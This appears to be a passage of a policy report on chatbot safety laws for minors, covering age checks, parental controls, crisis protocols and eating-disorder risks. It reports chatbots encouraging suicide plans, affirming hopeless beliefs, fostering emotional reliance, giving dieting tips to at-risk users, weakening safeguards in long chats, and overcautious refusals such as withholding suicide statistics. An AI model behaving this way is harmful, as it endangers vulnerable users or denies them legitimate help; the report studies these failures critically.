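If a provider fails to identify a user as a minor, she gets the adult product, with none of the settings or alerts that the law requires for minors. Her parents may believe that those protections are working. The mistake may not harm a contented 17-year-old who uses the chatbot for physics, but it could matter a great deal for a 13-year-old in trouble.

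Adults wrongly flagged as minors lose some features until they prove their age. On ChatGPT, these include romantic role-play and some violent material. Under Adam's Law, they would also face the time limits set for children. They can usually correct the error in a few minutes, but only by submitting a selfie or an identity document. Those who value their anonymity may accept the restrictions or stop using the service.

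An operator can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which it flags an account. If a lower threshold caught 95% of minors but flagged 15% of adults, the number of missed minors would halve to 500,000, and the number of wrongly flagged adults would triple to 13.5 million. For each additional minor caught, 18 more adults would be wrongly flagged. Whether that is worth it depends largely on how unpleasant it is for those adults to have the mistake corrected. A lower threshold is much easier to defend if the teen version is mild and the age check is quick and private.

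Flagged minors can also take the test meant to correct wrong flags, and some may pass as adults. If 5% of the nine million flagged minors passed a selfie check, another 450,000 would end up in the adult version. A regulator should therefore ask for the error rate of the whole process, not just the predictor, and for the rate at each age, since software that rarely misses a 13-year-old may still miss many 17-year-olds.

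### Linking a parent's account

Once an operator has identified a user as a child, it can link the child's account to a parent's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation by phone number or email for the other to accept. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. The parent can then set quiet hours, turn features such as memory or voice on and off, and receive alerts in a few serious situations. Linking doesn't let the parent read the teenager's conversations.

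While a teenager's ChatGPT account is linked to her parent's, she can't change the settings that the parent manages, but she can unlink the accounts at any time. If she does, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who can no longer control the settings, and the safety alerts stop.

Adam's Law gives parents a stronger position. Operators must keep strict defaults for memory, notifications and time unless a parent with a linked account relaxes them. A teenager would have less reason to unlink her account, because she would presumably return to the strict defaults. She might even ask a parent to link accounts to get more time. She has less reason to ask under ChatGPT's present arrangement, because memory is on by default where available and quiet hours are off. Linking accounts on ChatGPT mostly lets a parent add restrictions, although the parent may also be able to turn off the filter for sensitive content,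 which the teenager can't do herself.

The law requires operators to let parents block the chatbot entirely for a child under 16, but not for a 16- or 17-year-old. It also excludes the parents of emancipated minors, who are legally independent of them, probably to protect that independence. Read literally, though, the law leaves these minors with nobody who can relax the default settings, so a 17-year-old who lives alone and supports herself would have to keep a child's settings until she turns 18.

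Adam's Law doesn't specify how an operator should confirm that a linked adult is the child's parent. *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the federal CHATBOT Act has the same gap. Closing this gap would mean collecting more documents, such as birth certificates, from families.

Age prediction can also break the link between a parent's account and a teenager's. When ChatGPT classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it notifies both the parent and the teenager, removes the parental controls and turns off the teen protections. If the prediction is wrong, the teenager, as the account holder, has to verify her age. The parent can send a new invitation, but the link returns only if the teenager accepts it. An operator could avoid this by keeping an existing link until it has firmer evidence of age than a prediction.

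### How many families use the controls

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many families have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Torney and Radesky asked the company about this in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* on the day of the launch. They add that parental controls on social media haven't helped most families because people don't understand or don't adopt them.

The social media figures are low. Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snapchat's parent company, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. OpenAI's figure could be higher, because parents may worry more about chatbots than they did about Snapchat and the company has had a lot of publicity. But a law that depended on most parents linking their accounts would probably fail to protect most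 children.

If few parents link their accounts to their children's, the default settings will apply to nearly all minors. This is a good argument for making the defaults strict, as Adam's Law does, and for requiring evidence when lawmakers set them. A time limit that parents could easily lift may be almost permanent for a child whose parents don't know it exists.

The law tries to increase the use of parental controls by requiring operators to promote them through reminders, updates and tutorials. From 2028, operators must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The law doesn't require them to publish how many families use these features, although they could easily collect that figure.

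Even families that link accounts may not be covered right away. According to Geo News, OpenAI said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours because of security and scale.

### Privacy and anonymity

Any serious age check also applies to adults. According to Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, the federal bill would require everyone who uses a covered chatbot to create an account and verify their age, and entering a birth date wouldn't be enough. The think tank objects that adults would have to hand over identity documents or biometric data. EFF argues that the bill could extend to almost every public chatbot, including customer-service bots, and would discourage people from speaking freely.

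The privacy concern is well founded. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and sexuality partly because they can do so privately. Someone who has shown a passport may reasonably hold back, even if the company stores it separately from the conversation. Identity documents can also be stolen. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that attackers who had breached an outside contractor might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which Discord had collected partly to settle disputes about age.

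Supporters can answer that an age check need not collect so much. California's app signal gives the operator only an age bracket, which is far less revealing than a passport. OpenAI receives a birth date or an estimated age, never the user's selfie or identity document, and Persona deletes the images within seven days. Deletion limits the damage from a breach but doesn't rule one out. Behavioural prediction avoids documents for most people, but it analyses what they talk about and when. An adult who dislikes that can verify with Persona instead, though that is also intrusive. The cryptographic credential is the best answer in principle, and regulators could do more to favour it.

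The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* would require children to use chatbots through family accounts and teenagers to have verifiable parental consent. The consent process would have to offer parents a family account with a "full record of the conversations and activity" of their teenager and tools for analysing those records. EFF argues that this would create a store of very personal material that hackers, identity thieves and opposing parties in lawsuits would want. It also objects to treating a 17-year-old like an eight-year-old, and points out that 17-year-olds don't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book.

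EFF expects the bill to lead companies to verify users' ages, although it doesn't formally require them to. The bill's duties begin when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, so a cautious company will want proof of who is a child, who is a teenager and who is a parent.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) supports the bill by arguing that parents should be able to limit harmful features, protect their children's privacy and guide how chatbots interact with them. EFF would leave families free to choose a service that offers such controls. *Model Legislation*, from the conservative think tank EPPC, answers this kind of argument by saying that parents can't find and close every route a child might take to an AI companion, so the companies should be responsible. The low uptake of voluntary controls supports that answer.

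It doesn't support giving parents the transcripts, though. ChatGPT already lets parents manage settings and receive alerts without reading conversations, so a legislature can involve parents without creating the archive EFF fears. A teenager who knows her mother can read everything may also stop telling the chatbot about her troubles, or switch to one with weaker protections.

### When the parent is the danger

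Involving parents assumes that they will help. A girl may be confiding in a chatbot because her stepfather hits her, or a boy because his parents would throw him out if they knew he was gay. For them, an alert sent home could be worse than no alert.

Adam's Law makes some allowance for children whom notifying a parent could endanger. In the most serious cases of suicide risk, an operator may notify a linked parent only if doing so doesn't "risk a threat of serious harm to the child". It must tell the child that it is notifying the parent, and must have warned her beforehand, in language she can understand, that this could happen. The operator can instead offer to connect her directly to a crisis helpline, without involving a parent. The law also leaves the chatbot free to give a child information about abuse and neglect.

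The exception is valuable, but an operator can use it only if it knows about the danger. A child who writes "I want to die" may have mentioned her violent stepfather only in a conversation three weeks earlier. The law's memory restrictions don't cover safety information, so the operator should be able to take that earlier conversation into account, and it would be wise to check for signs of violence at home before sending any alert. Where the signs are unclear, the helpline is usually the safer choice.

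ChatGPT lets either the parent or the teenager unlink their accounts, so a teenager can end a controlling parent's supervision. But ChatGPT notifies the parent when this happens, which could cause trouble at home.

The Californian exception also has two gaps. When an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, a separate section requires it to notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so. That section doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes. A court could decide that notifying a violent parent isn't practicable, but the legislature should have written that into the law. The same section preserves a parent's ability to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law. If that information includes her chats, a parent whom the operator had good reason not to alert might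 still be able to obtain them.

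## Responding to suicidal and self-harm talk

A crisis response protocol sets out in advance what happens when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The operator's software detects the signs and assesses how serious they are. The chatbot then changes its reply and points the user to outside help. In the most serious cases, the operator also alerts someone else, such as a parent. Afterwards the operator may follow up, and it should keep records.

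State laws give detailed requirements for the referral but few details on most other steps. The table compares the California Legislature's SB 243 with the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Adam's Law. Calling or texting 988 reaches the American Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. A youthline is a peer-support service for young people.

| Step | SB 243 | Oregon | Adam's Law (children only) |
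|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation | Evidence-based methods for detecting ideation or intent | No method named |
| Judge severity | One level | Extra step for users who keep expressing ideation | Extra step for a "credible and imminent threat" |
| Change the reply | Prevent suicide or self-harm "content" | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm | Reduce the risk of statements that promote them |
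| Refer | Hotline or crisis text line | 988 with a link, or a youthline for users under 25 | Clear referral to a crisis service |
| Escalate | Nothing | "Additional intervention" based on clinical best practices | Parent notice or a direct helpline connection |
| Follow up | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Keep records | Yearly count of referrals, sent to the state from 1 July 2027 | Yearly public count of referrals | Some conversations, for at least three years |

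Tobey and colleagues write that only Hawaii's and Oregon's laws refer to clinical practice, but California's SB 243 uses the same phrase about evidence-based methods as Hawaii's law. None of the three states explains which methods qualify.

### Detecting the signal

A detector that looks only for certain words blocks innocent homework and misses a boy who writes that everyone would be better off without him. Saltz and Leibowicz count remarks about being a burden or not belonging among the implicit signs of risk, which are harder to detect than explicit statements. The strongest predictors are past suicide attempts and past self-harm, but a chatbot usually has no information about either unless the user mentions it.

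A classifier that scores each message separately can catch indirect phrases, but it will miss signs that look unremarkable on their own. A teenager may mention that she isn't sleeping, an hour later that she has left the band, and then that she has given away her guitar. Only a classifier that reads the whole conversation can connect these remarks. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that chatbots on every platform tested missed such scattered warning signs in teenagers' messages.

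OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admits that the company's filters failed to block some replies they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting its thresholds in response.

### Judging severity

Many clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which ranges from wishing to be dead, through thinking about killing oneself, to intending to act on a plan. People move up and down this range, sometimes within one conversation, so a protocol should reassess severity with each message. Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians debate whether to assign risk levels at all, since a person labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned. A low score is therefore a poor reason to withhold a helpline number.

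A chatbot, unlike a filter, can ask users about suicidal thoughts. Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that trains ordinary people to help someone in a suicidal crisis, begins with asking directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan. Research has found no sign that asking gives people the idea.

Chatbots have struggled most with suicide-related questions that carry intermediate risk. In 2025, RAND researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on questions with different levels of risk. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, the chatbots matched expert judgement when the risk was very low or very high but varied considerably in between. Gemini was so cautious that it wouldn't say how many Americans die by suicide each year.

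Adam's Law requires its extra step only when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so an operator with no procedure for deciding this might argue that it never made a determination. A careful operator would work with a clinician to write criteria, such as a stated intention to act soon, and record how it applied them.

Talk of self-harm without a wish to die needs a different reply from suicidal talk. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-tested treatments, teaches people other ways to get through intense distress while acknowledging what self-harm does for them. All three laws require a crisis referral in both cases.

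### Changing the reply without ending the conversation

Some operators have used a hard stop, in which the chatbot shows a helpline number and declines to continue. This is cheap and easy to test, and a chatbot that has stopped replying can't encourage self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz consider it inadequate. Someone who has just confided a wish to die, perhaps for the first time, gets what looks like a rejection, and the chatbot loses the chance to ask whether she is in immediate danger. She may also avoid mentioning these thoughts next time.

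The Raines accuse OpenAI of the opposite error, saying ChatGPT kept their son talking when it should have refused. Both criticisms can be right, because a chatbot can withhold anything that would help a person harm herself without refusing to talk to her. It can still ask how she is, listen, and help her think of someone to call.

SB 243 blurs the distinction between discussing suicide and encouraging it. An operator's annual report must describe its measures to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", which a cautious lawyer could read as a ban on discussing the subject. Oregon's ban on content that "encourages" suicide or self-harm is better drafted because it still allows chatbots to discuss them.

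In early tests, chatbots often withdrew from conversations about suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, in which four mental-health professionals defined a good reply as one that acknowledges the risk, shows concern, encourages the person to seek help, names a specific service and invites them to keep talking. Few of the six models tested consistently kept the conversation open. Sentio, which trains therapists, describes another clinician-led evaluation in which a model withdrew further as users revealed more risk.

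A chatbot that stays in the conversation can also do harm if it is sycophantic, because it may affirm both a user's pain and her belief that she is a burden. A skilled therapist accepts that the pain is real while gently questioning the belief.

Clinicians often write a safety plan with a patient, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. A chatbot could help draft one. But Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots that aren't regulated medical devices from trying to treat a child's mental health, and it is not yet clear whether a safety plan counts as treatment. Many operators will probably avoid the risk and offer only a phone number.

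### Whether helpline referrals work

Evidence that talking to a helpline counsellor helps is better than evidence that a referral leads someone to call. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths* cites studies in which most people who contacted 988 felt less depressed after speaking to a counsellor.

Research conflicts on whether the 988 Lifeline reduces suicide deaths. The 988 number launched in July 2022, replacing a longer one. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports a study that found 35,529 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after the launch, compared with the 39,901 predicted from earlier trends. Deaths were 18.2% below expectation in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below in states with low uptake. The researchers found no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. However,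 an expert quoted by Scientific American points out that states with high uptake may also have invested more in suicide prevention generally.

*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) instead compares states by how many calls their centres had failed to answer before the launch. States that had missed the most calls improved their answering most, but their suicide deaths did not detectably fall relative to other states. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run reduction from the extra capacity. This method can't detect a benefit that reached every state equally, such as a number that is easier to remember, so both studies could be right.

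Neither study tested a referral from a chatbot. Nepal, Heo and colleagues note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) that only a minority of people who see helpline details while searching online about suicide go on to call. A referral is worth making because it takes so little effort, but an operator shouldn't assume it has dealt with the crisis.

The form of the referral probably matters. In the RAND test, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number. Clinicians prefer a warm handoff, in which one provider directly connects the patient to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research showing that this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The direct helpline connection in Adam's Law is closer to a warm handoff than giving the user a phone number, though nobody briefs the counsellor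 who answers.

### When the user says no

Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond after a user declines help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements adapted from the Columbia scale. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

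The chatbots made a referral in their first reply in all but eight of the conversations, but they differed widely in how long they persisted after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help after an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, meaning that it nearly always stopped at the first refusal. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

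How often a chatbot asks about a user's safety is a poor measure of care on its own. The four Claude models asked in nearly every reply after the user refused outside help, but rarely recommended that help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 0.7% of its replies once the subject changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help early also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. When a user said they would rather keep talking to it, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Under Adam's Law, operators must guard against encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support, and this reply comes close to encouraging that reliance.

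Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Asking this more often looks like the easiest improvement. The reason matters because a user who fears forced hospitalization needs a different response from one who hates phone calls.

Oregon's rule on continued ideation would apply to many such conversations, but operators have little established clinical practice to draw on. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kinds of continued engagement lead people to seek help. Their own results may not reflect real use, because they reached the models through developers' interfaces, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add, and because real people vary their refusals.

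### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them are in crisis, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of the users in crisis (90% sensitivity) and 1% of the others (99% specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
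| Not in crisis | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in eight is correct. Raising sensitivity to 99% would barely change that proportion, but raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and make more than half of the alerts correct.

A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a gentler reply and a helpline number. But if these million users were all children with linked accounts and the operator passed on every alert, nearly 10,000 families a week would receive a frightening false alarm. If the alerts went to the police, officers would visit nearly 10,000 people who weren't in crisis. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, low for showing a helpline number and much higher for contacting anyone other than the user.

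Human reviewers can check the alerts before anyone acts on them. If they confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones, they would pass on about 1,215 correct alerts and 500 mistaken ones. About seven in ten of the alerts passed on would be correct, but the reviewers would also dismiss 135 people in real danger. At ten minutes a case, the work would take 47 full-time reviewers. A service with 900 million weekly users would need more than 42,000, so a very large operator can realistically send only its highest-scoring alerts to a person.

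### Telling a parent, a friend or the police

The text of Adam's Law on GovBuddy requires "at least one of" two actions: notifying a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or giving the child direct access to a helpline. If the child has no linked account, only the helpline option is available. The law requires parental notice only after a known death or serious self-harm resulting from the conversations, and then only where practicable, although some press reports have described it as mandatory.

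The choice is sensible because many alerts would be false. A wrongly flagged child can ignore a helpline button but can't undo a message to her mother. An operator could show the button immediately and contact a parent only after a person has reviewed the conversation. A helpline button alone may not help a child who refuses to call, and she may be the one who most needs an adult to know.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to suicide or self-harm in teenagers' chats with Meta AI. Staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes to a parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will prove unnecessary. Parents may well prefer this, but a teenager who has set off an unnecessary alert may be more guarded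 the next time.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adult users can nominate another adult to be alerted, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief message without chat details. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. That could be too long for someone about to harm themselves, so the chatbot has to show helpline details at once.

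Calling the police is the hardest step to justify on uncertain evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can endanger people from groups at higher risk of police violence, and that fear of it stops some people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy. Meta announced in July 2026 that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. The best argument for keeping the option is that a police visit can save someone who has already acted, but the false-alarm figures support reserving it for cases that a person has reviewed.

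### Following up and keeping records

A user who changes the subject may still be in danger. In Nepal and colleagues' test, 54% of conversations included another referral after the user switched to medieval history. The odds of another referral were about ten times higher when the user had stated an intent to act than when the user had only wished to be dead, as they should be. A chatbot could also ask the next day how the user is, but Adam's Law turns off push notifications for children by default, so a child would normally not see the question until they opened the app.

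The records that SB 243 and Oregon require will be little help in judging whether a protocol works. Both laws require operators to report the number of referrals. In the screening example, an operator that showed a helpline card after every alert would report 11,335 referrals, without separating the 1,350 people in crisis from the rest. Operators would learn more by also recording the level of severity, whether the user opened the helpline link, and whether the user expressed suicidal thoughts again.

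Adam's Law requires operators to preserve conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The duty begins when the operator has sent a notice under its crisis protocol or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself. An operator that chooses the helpline instead of notifying a parent apparently need not preserve anything unless it learns of such harm. Investigators could then lack the conversation in the cases where no parent knew. The operator also can't delete a child's account while it is linked to a preserved record, so a girl who recovers at 15 might have to wait until she is 18 to have her account removed.

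### A test of six products at two stages of crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of chatbots tested through their public interfaces. The study, by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (a government agency) and the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 960 conversations with Replika, four general-purpose assistants and three Character.AI personas: a friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader.

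A language model played six invented Singaporean users, including a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy and a 68-year-old widow. Each user appeared at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan and then with an explicit plan. There were ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of product, user and stage. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked the chatbot's replies for nine red flags, which were harmful behaviours such as shaming the user, endorsing hopeless beliefs or advancing a plan. One reply could receive several flags.

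| Product | Conversations with at least five red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest products had at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations. Most of GPT-5.5's flags at the earlier stage were for displacing human contact, which is less serious than encouraging a plan.

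The products diverged further once the user had a plan. The share of conversations with five or more red flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Replika averaged 6 red flags per conversation at the first stage and 18 at the planning stage. In 71% of the companion apps' planning conversations, at least one reply glorified or normalised suicide, advanced the plan or gave harmful information. For the 13-year-old girl with a plan, companion apps averaged 16.0 red flags per conversation and the assistants averaged 6.2.

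Companion apps offered a crisis referral in only 5.4% of conversations at the first stage and 17.9% at the second, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the assistants. By then, SB 243 had required such referrals in California for several months. The test used Singaporean personas, so it doesn't show that the apps broke California law, but a Californian regulator would have good reason to repeat it.

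Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok detected the risk in 85% of its conversations but still had one of the worst safety records. In one Character.AI conversation, the user discussed a plan throughout, but a content filter did not interrupt until turn 18, and the chatbot then carried on as before. Better detection would not have fixed either problem. The therapist persona's score is also a reason not to trust a chatbot's label. Scienceline (2026) describes an earlier test of 29 chatbots in which the 24 intended for mental-health care also fell short.

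The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the red flags, but they did not review how GPT-5.4 labelled the conversations. Because OpenAI made GPT-5.4, the model may also have favoured OpenAI's product. A stricter judge could change the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.5 but would probably not close the gap between them and the companion apps.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

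In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

Nobody has fully explained why safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but several causes are plausible. A model composes each reply from all the text in front of it. If most of its safety training used short exchanges, that training may not carry over to a conversation of several hundred messages. The operator's instructions also become a tiny part of the text as the conversation grows, and models tend to continue in an established tone. A sycophantic model that agreed with a hopeless remark early on may build on it later. A filter that checks only the latest message can't detect that a harmless-looking question follows a disclosure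 from an hour before.

A simple remedy is to shorten conversations, so the one-hour session limit in Adam's Law may help, although it mainly targets overuse. A new session drops the tone built up in the last one, but the chatbot may also lose the information that the user is at risk.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to interpret later requests in light of earlier distress. In its own tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

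These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A mistaken note about suicide could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later chats. Still, users in OpenAI's tests showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests the method does little harm to ordinary chats.

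Outside tests have not yet covered the conversation lengths that matter most. Conversations in both 2026 studies lasted roughly 20 turns, while Adam Raine's parents say he was having hundreds of chats a day by the end of his life.

The law may also hinder the most promising remedy, safety summaries. Adam's Law permits them, but New York's twelve-hour memory limit has no safety exception. From 1 January 2027, an operator that used the previous day's summary about a New York teenager could be breaking the law.

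## Disordered eating and delusional beliefs

A crisis filter checks for signs that a user wants to die or hurt themselves, but a teenager with anorexia may never give any. She asks about calories, exercise and what to cook for dinner, as millions of healthy people do. A man slipping into a delusion may ask a chatbot to check his new theory of gravity. Each message looks ordinary, and the danger comes from who is asking and how the messages add up over days or weeks.

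The user may not see the danger either. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many people with eating disorders experience restriction as progress towards a goal rather than as a symptom. They therefore see nothing to disclose. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence, so people rarely report their own delusions.

### Ordinary diet advice and the Tessa chatbot

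For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about eating disorders and AI. They sorted the risks into seven kinds:

- general diet and health advice;
- encouragement of disordered behaviour;
- help with hiding symptoms;
- pictures or text that glorify thinness;
- support for a user's low opinion of herself;
- too much attention to the body;
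- stereotypes about who gets ill.

General advice is the hardest of these to filter because it is often correct. One psychologist said that a donut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. People with anorexia may also turn a recommended amount into a rigid rule. Yet an early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, left dieting advice out of its eating-disorder category.

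In 2023 Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, gave weight-loss tips to Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. She had asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and the tips soon followed. Researchers had built Tessa to choose among prewritten replies, but in 2022 Cass, the company that operated it, added a feature that could compose new ones. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

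According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), NEDA says it neither knew of nor approved the change, while Cass says the contract covered it. Another charity's director had already complained in October 2022 that Tessa was urging her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this wording came from the prewritten script, but the researchers who built Tessa deny writing it.

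The public later used a different product from the one the researchers had studied. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment for a substantially modified chatbot, and that assessment would catch a change like this one if the law covered the chatbot.

### What researchers found when they asked about food

Early tests used fairly crude measures. *AI and Eating Disorders*, a 2023 report from CCDH, which campaigns against online harm, found that popular AI tools produced harmful eating-disorder content 41% of the time. Later studies examined what makes a reply unsafe.

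*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 11,712 prompts, each of which joined a statement about the user to a request. Either part could be ordinary or risky. A risky statement might disclose an eating disorder, and a risky request might ask for a severely restrictive meal plan. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused outright.

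| Statement and request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary statement, risky request | 0% | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Risky statement, ordinary request | 45.9% | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Both risky | 69.5% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

The models reacted mainly to what users said about themselves. They usually complied when someone asked for a dangerously small amount of food without mentioning an illness. A clinician rated 268 of the replies and judged only 44.7% safe. When the request was risky but what the user said about themselves was ordinary, she judged 71.4% of each model's replies unsafe.

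She rated every outright refusal safe, which makes the cautious models look better than they are. In one prompt, a person with anorexia asks whether she can eat butter. A flat refusal gives her no bad advice, but it may confirm her fear that butter is dangerous. The clinicians warned that a good reply needs empathy as well as safety.

Wang and colleagues tested newer open models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) on 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum. They asked each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles that varied race, sex and body size. The models refused only 0.04% of the time. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a profile, even though the questions often contained the forum's slang. A profile that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

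Body size affected scores more than gender or race did. Answers to profiles with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher than answers to those with a high one on two models, and 25 points higher on Qwen. The gaps between women and men, and between White users and Black or Asian users, were generally under five points. Some extra caution towards thin users is justified, because the profiles also gave a target weight, and wanting to stay thin or get thinner is a warning sign in a very thin person. But people at higher weights can have severe restrictive disorders too. Maxwell, who exposed Tessa's advice, told Winecoff and Klyman that she went undiagnosed for 19 years and almost died.

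The true results may be worse than these scores. Claude graded the answers, and when a clinician checked a sample, Claude had rated the risk lower than she did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%.

Models can recognise eating disorders when asked to assess a patient. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written case and asked what the problem was. It identified a possible eating disorder in every response when the patient's weight was low or average, and in 90% when it was higher. Human clinicians had done so in 47% of responses for low weight, 21% for average weight and 16% for higher weight. But a model asked for a meal plan tends to write one rather than look for an illness. The remedy is therefore mainly to get models to use their medical knowledge unprompted.

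Commercial models have the same weakness in longer conversations. Axios reported in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that the safety company Mpathic tested six leading models, and all did worse on eating disorders than on suicide and missed subtler signs. Mpathic has an interest in finding problems because AI laboratories pay it to help improve their models, but its result fits the independent studies.

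### What the law requires about eating disorders

Adam's Law includes a duty to guard against encouraging disordered eating, as clinical standards define it. That duty covers a chatbot that praises a child for skipping meals. It probably doesn't cover one that gives accurate calorie figures to a child who is already eating too little, although the tests suggest that such replies are a large part of the problem. A chatbot that helps a child hide symptoms may breach the separate rule against discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health concern.

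California's crisis protocols cover only suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot need not give a referral to a girl who writes that she hasn't eaten for three days, unless a court treats starvation as self-harm. Washington's protocol explicitly includes eating disorders. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the twelve state laws they compared extend the protocol to further harms, including eating disorders. Colorado also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as dietitians.

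An operator covered by Washington's rule should check that the service it refers users to still exists and treats eating disorders. A suicide line isn't an eating-disorder service, and the National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline in 2023, the year it withdrew its chatbot, Tessa.

### How a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

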